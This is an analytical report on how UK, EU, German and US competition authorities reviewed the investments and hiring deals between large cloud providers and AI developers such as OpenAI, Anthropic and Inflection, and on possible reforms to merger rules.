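US law sets no minimum level of influence. The Supreme Court applied Section 7 of the Clayton Act to du Pont's stake in General Motors, but the section covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and courts have read "assets" broadly. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) describe a case in which a court treated an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, with a 27.5% commission, as a purchase of assets. Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models might have counted as one too.

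Buyers must notify the US authorities before some large purchases, mainly those of voting shares and assets. Buying non-voting shares, such as Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, ordinarily requires no notice. A purely passive investor can also buy up to 10% of a company's votes without notice, but an investor that plans to propose directors or shape business decisions does not count as passive. The government can still sue over purchases that are exempt from notice.

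Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person, or two representatives of one company, from serving as directors or officers of two competing companies above a certain size. Amazon and Google have no directors at Anthropic, so the rule doesn't obviously apply to them. The law mentions directors and officers but not observers, although an observer like the one Microsoft briefly had at OpenAI can hear much of what a director hears.

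| | Minimum influence | Size or local connection |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Material influence | UK sales of the target, or a combined share of supply |
| EU | Decisive influence | High sales thresholds, or a referral from a member state |
| Germany | Competitively significant influence | Sales thresholds, or a deal above €400 million and substantial German operations |
| US | None | A likely effect on competition in some US market |

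### Microsoft and OpenAI in the UK

The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, about two weeks after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive. The timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the authority formally opened the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, so nearly all the work took place before the statutory timetable began.

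Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This admission carried little risk, because the four-month limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials had not looked into the 2019 investment because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK at the time. When Microsoft told them about its new $10 billion investment in February 2023, they decided not to investigate because they thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed.

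OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing five critical inputs through which Microsoft could potentially put pressure on it, though the published decision leaves out most of the details. Both companies had earlier had a reason to play down Microsoft's power, but by then OpenAI was planning a reorganisation that needed Microsoft's cooperation, which gave it a reason to draw attention to that power.

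The evidence on voting rights favoured Microsoft because its rights covered only the usual protections for investors. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed this right. Internal documents showed more influence than the contracts did. Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to affect commercial decisions. OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's money by late 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

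Altman's return to OpenAI prompted the inquiry but turned out to be weak evidence that Microsoft controlled the company. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. It commented on the proposed new board only through Altman. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played important parts.

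Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through its supply of computing power. Its exclusive right to supply OpenAI had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Even after Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal for new capacity in January 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought Microsoft could use computing power to exert "a high degree of influence".

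Microsoft's licence and consent rights were the third source of influence. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product through OpenAI's API instead. Microsoft cited OpenAI's later deal with Apple as proof that OpenAI was independent, but the CMA noted that Microsoft seemed content with that deal. OpenAI's decision to connect ChatGPT to Google Drive, which competes directly with Microsoft's OneDrive, is a better example of its independence.

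The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's policy. It therefore had no power to review the partnership "in its current form". The decision covered only that form, and it relied particularly on contract changes that Microsoft had announced just six weeks earlier. The CMA did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI had one cloud supplier and far fewer investors.

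TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' argument that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have affected the result. In January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The decision can be explained by the published evidence without political pressure, but the CMA blacked out so much of that evidence that outsiders can't check how close the case was.

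Even if the CMA's judgement was right, the time limit is a problem. A cloud company can gain influence over a developer that has no UK customers, wait a few months, and keep that influence after the developer has become one of the best-known companies in the world. In the du Pont case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court asked whether the stake threatened competition at the time the government sued, about thirty years after du Pont bought it.

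### Amazon, Google and Anthropic in the UK

In September 2024, the CMA ended its review of Amazon's first $4 billion of investment in Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over the company. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several features that could in some circumstances contribute to influence. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, distributed its models, and had a right to consult and advise its managers on significant business issues. None of these arrangements was exclusive.

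Amazon also had a right to be told about a possible change of control at Anthropic in time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. This right could discourage other buyers, who might spend months on a bid only for Amazon to beat it, even though it gives Amazon no say in Anthropic's daily business.

The CMA didn't have to weigh any of this because the deal failed the size tests. Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%.

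In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), published two months after the Amazon decision, the CMA did assess influence and found that Google had too little. Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. It had consultation rights like Amazon's, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic bought computing from Amazon as well as Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The two companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly about technical work. The supply, distribution and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for any business decision.

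Google secured its consultation rights in a side letter first signed in October 2022. Although the CMA had a specialist team looking for unreported deals, it learned about these rights only in April 2024, through its investigation of Amazon.

Anthropic would almost certainly meet the sales test today. Parliament raised the threshold to £100 million (roughly $130 million) from January 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the third quarter of 2026, is about $67 billion, so UK customers would need to provide only 0.2% of it.

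A new review could well reach the same conclusion about Google's influence, because Google still has no ordinary votes and competes with other suppliers for Anthropic's business. A review would also need a recent deal. Google completed its $10 billion share purchase by 20 November 2026, so the four-month limit would normally run until about 20 March 2027. But the purchase gave Google no votes, and its percentage stake is no larger than it was in early 2025.

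Amazon's position is harder to predict because the CMA did not decide whether Amazon already had material influence in 2024. If it did, another purchase would move Amazon to a higher level of control only if it gave Amazon de facto control.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, as a merger, although Microsoft bought no majority stake. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection continued as a separate company.

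The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that a merger can involve a business activity as well as a legal company. AI technology dates quickly, so the people who develop it are central to the business. With the team and a licence from Inflection, Microsoft could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA thought hiring a team with the right knowledge might count as a merger even without other assets.

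To apply the share-of-supply test, the CMA used data on UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It found that Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of more than 25%, with Inflection contributing between 0% and 5%. The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. ChatGPT was far more popular than Microsoft's own chatbot, so the deal probably passed the test only because ChatGPT was included. The CMA soon found that it could not review Microsoft's influence over OpenAI itself.

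The CMA then found that the deal would not substantially reduce competition. Pi had few UK users and had struggled to gain more. Competitors did not see its main distinguishing feature, emotional intelligence, as a serious threat, and they could copy many of the features Inflection was developing. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers saw an advantage over more established suppliers. This is the only one of the four UK decisions in which the CMA reached a conclusion about the effect on competition.

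Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also decided that the deal was in principle a merger, because the staff transfer and the licence together amounted to a takeover, valued at more than €400 million. However, it could not review the deal because Pi had too few German users, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024).

Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine the Inflection deal. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal under their own laws. The seven countries then withdrew their requests, so the Commission took no decision on the deal.

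### The European Commission and Germany on OpenAI

In January 2024 the European Commission (2024) announced that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Campaign groups urged it to do so. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024) argued that the investment gave Microsoft significant influence. Microsoft may well have had such influence, but that is not enough under the EU test. A Commission spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission would first have to find "a change of control on a lasting basis".

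Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that the Commission had found no change of control at OpenAI. "So we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over," she said, as The Decoder reported. The Commission had begun asking Microsoft's competitors whether its exclusive rights at OpenAI harmed them, according to another Fortune (2024) article. It could examine those rights under the rules on anticompetitive agreements and dominant companies, which apply even if Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI.

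That September, in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) said that officials had looked closely at control even before Altman's dismissal. She thought partnerships like this one were good for competition in principle, because they give developers the resources they need, but that exclusive rights could strengthen companies that were already powerful. The Commission published much less of its reasoning than the CMA did, so outsiders can't compare how the two weighed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers.

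The Bundeskartellamt had reached its decision on OpenAI in November 2023, two days before the board dismissed Altman. Its view of Microsoft's influence was similar to the CMA's. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* says that Microsoft gained competitively significant influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany until 2023, and the authority didn't think that year's investment had increased Microsoft's influence. LexBlog expected the authority to return to the case soon, because OpenAI now had significant German business and Microsoft seemed likely to become more involved.

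The reorganisation of October 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's shares. German law treats a purchase that takes an investor to 25% of a company's capital or votes as a merger, so the deal could have needed approval in Germany even if it gave Microsoft no more influence in practice. In the UK, the shareholding would be more consistent with material influence than with de facto control, since OpenAI's foundation still appoints the board.

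### What the FTC study could and couldn't find

In January 2024, the FTC sent orders to five companies to study three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. It received their answers through that September. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. The FTC therefore didn't have to show that anyone had acquired influence before it studied the partnerships.

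According to the FTC staff report, the cloud providers held significant equity and some rights to revenue. The agreements also left open the possibility of a provider later buying the whole developer. Control rights varied widely and included consultation rights, exclusive or preferential treatment for the provider and, in some cases, possible influence through board seats.

Staff saw circular spending as one way for a provider to reduce its possible losses. The partners shared technical documents, and some agreements let them place engineers in each other's companies, share training data or design chips together. A provider could also see a developer's finances and customer usage figures.

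A developer that wanted to leave its provider might be bound by a contract requiring exclusivity or minimum spending, and its software might not run on another company's chips. For example, CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software for programming AI chips, works only on Nvidia's own.

The report has serious limits, which staff acknowledged. It is not a legal or economic analysis, and it doesn't assess whether anyone broke the law. The confidential evidence came only from the five companies, so it can't show whether other developers had trouble getting chips. Staff also removed names to protect business secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding describes. This is a problem because the partnerships were so different. For example, OpenAI had an exclusive cloud provider at the time, unlike Anthropic.

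Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to Section 5, which discussed how the partnerships might affect access to chips and talent, switching costs, and confidential information. He argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. "Readers should skip Section 5 of the Report," he wrote, or read it with great scepticism. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

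Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to stop them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also worried that early regulation could hold the technology back or drive it abroad.

His objection is strongest on predictions about competitors, because the study collected no confidential evidence from them. It is weaker on switching costs, which can be judged without forecasting the AI market. If a developer has promised to spend $8 billion with one provider, leaving will cost it more than if it had made no promise. It is harder to say whether the promise harms competition, because other providers can still compete for whatever the developer buys above the promised amount.

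### Which decisions found no harm

The CMA said only that it lacked the power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and wrote in its decision that this was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, made the same point publicly, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) uses the word "cleared", which is common but misleading here because clearing a merger normally means examining it and allowing it.

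| Authority and deal | Enough influence? | Why the case ended | Did it assess harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, since 2019, but no later move to control | No new merger | No |
| CMA, Amazon and Anthropic | Undecided | Too little UK business | No |
| CMA, Google and Anthropic | No | No material influence | No |
| CMA, Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | No substantial loss of competition | Yes |
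| European Commission, Microsoft and OpenAI | No | No lasting control | Not as a merger |
| Bundeskartellamt, Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, since 2019 or 2021 | Too little German business at the time | No |
| Bundeskartellamt, Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | Too little German business | No |

A finding that two companies are separate also subjects their agreements to competition law. The law generally treats a parent and a company it controls as a single business, so a contract between them can't be an unlawful agreement between competitors. The Bundeskartellamt did not consider Microsoft and OpenAI affiliated, and it pointed out that their cooperation therefore had to comply with the ordinary rules of competition law. An authority could still challenge an exclusivity clause or an exchange of confidential information, even though it couldn't stop the investment.

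A case against anticompetitive conduct is usually slower than merger review. The authority has to prove that an agreement restricts competition, or that a dominant company has abused its position, often after the harm has begun. Merger review lets an authority block a deal because it will probably harm competition.

### What has changed since 2024

In January 2025 the UK widened its rules on large companies buying small ones. The CMA can now review a deal if one company supplies at least a third of some product or service in the UK and has more than £350 million of UK sales, as long as the target has some connection to the country. The two companies don't have to sell the same thing. Amazon is one of the two largest cloud providers in the UK, with roughly a third of the market, so its Anthropic deal might well have passed this test. The CMA would then have had to decide whether Amazon had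 material influence over Anthropic.

Under UK rules, Google must also report certain deals and wait before completing them. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Google and Apple are the first companies with "strategic market status", a UK label for the most powerful digital companies, which brings this requirement. For example, they must report a deal worth at least £25 million if it brings their holding in a company to 15% of its shares or votes. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic at the listing, so it could have to report a fairly small further increase.

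Other British reforms could have the opposite effect. Cleary Gottlieb also describes plans to tie the share-of-supply test to the products that raise the competition concern, which would give officials less freedom to define a market so that a deal falls under review. The government has also planned to consult on replacing the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases.

The EU can still review a deal as a merger only if the investor gains control. The Commission began revising its merger guidelines in 2025, but these explain how it judges a merger's effects and can't change which deals count as mergers. Since losing the Illumina case, it has relied more on countries that can call in small deals under their own laws and refer them to it. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission approved the deal in December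 2024. Such referrals don't let the Commission review deals that give the investor no control, because it must still apply its own definition of a merger.

In the US, the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024, according to press reports, and continued it after Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. Unlike the study, this investigation can lead to a lawsuit. By early December 2026 the FTC had not publicly sued over any of the three partnerships, and no authority was known to have opened a review because of Anthropic's listing.

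### Would different rules work better?

The deals escaped review for different reasons, so no single reform would have caught all of them.

| Obstacle | Example | Change that might have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| The influence began too long ago | Microsoft and OpenAI in the UK | A new review once the developer reaches a certain size |
| The developer had too few local sales | Amazon and Anthropic in the UK | A test based on the value of the deal |
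| The developer had too few local operations | Both Microsoft deals in Germany | A looser test of local activity |
| The investor had no control | Microsoft and OpenAI in the EU | A power to review minority stakes |

Requiring more disclosure would be the cheapest change. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, and lawmakers could extend this duty to minority stakes, convertible notes and the supply contracts signed alongside them. The CMA's late discovery of Google's side letter shows why this would be useful. Authorities could receive the full terms in confidence, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their chip prices to competitors. The main expense would be paperwork, which would cost little compared with an investment of several billion dollars.

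The Commission proposed something similar in 2014. Companies would have had to report stakes of about 20% or more in competitors, suppliers or customers, and stakes of 5% to 20% that came with extra rights, such as a board seat or access to sensitive commercial information. The Commission later dropped the plan because it doubted that the benefits justified the burden. That was reasonable when few such stakes seemed harmful. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic looks like the kind of case the second category was meant for, because Amazon also gets information as Anthropic's supplier and reseller.

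Lower review thresholds would let authorities examine more deals before they closed, but a small developer with three months of cash left can't wait six months for permission to accept an investment. A threshold based on deal value reduces this problem. In an earlier FTC study of 616 unreported purchases by five large technology companies, 65% were worth between $1 million and $25 million. A threshold of several hundred million dollars would exempt deals of that size and still cover every major cloud investment in OpenAI and Anthropic. Germany's experience shows that a value threshold won't achieve much if the law also requires substantial local business from a company that has barely begun to sell anything.

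Lawmakers could go further and separate the businesses, by forbidding cloud providers either to own shares in the developers they supply or to develop competing models. The first rule would remove a provider's financial reason to favour a developer it partly owns, but the developer would still depend on the provider's chips. The second would remove a provider's reason to favour its own models, but it would force Google to split off one of the few developers that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

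A ban on shareholdings would also affect new developers more than established ones. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from the public at its listing, more than Amazon and Google have invested in it, so it could probably replace them as investors today. In 2023 it had little revenue and needed both money and scarce chips, which Amazon and Google could provide together. A ban then might have left OpenAI with one fewer serious competitor. A ban now would make a new developer in the position Anthropic was in then find its money elsewhere, while Anthropic and OpenAI would keep what cloud money has already helped them build.

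Limits on particular contract terms carry less of this risk. A regulator could allow the investment but set an end date for exclusive supply, forbid cloud staff from sharing a developer's data with the provider's own model team, or require the provider to offer scarce chips to other developers on comparable terms. The chip requirement would be the hardest to enforce, because a provider can usually find a technical reason why one customer's chips arrived later than another's. End dates are much easier to check, and OpenAI's experience after Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights suggests they would matter.
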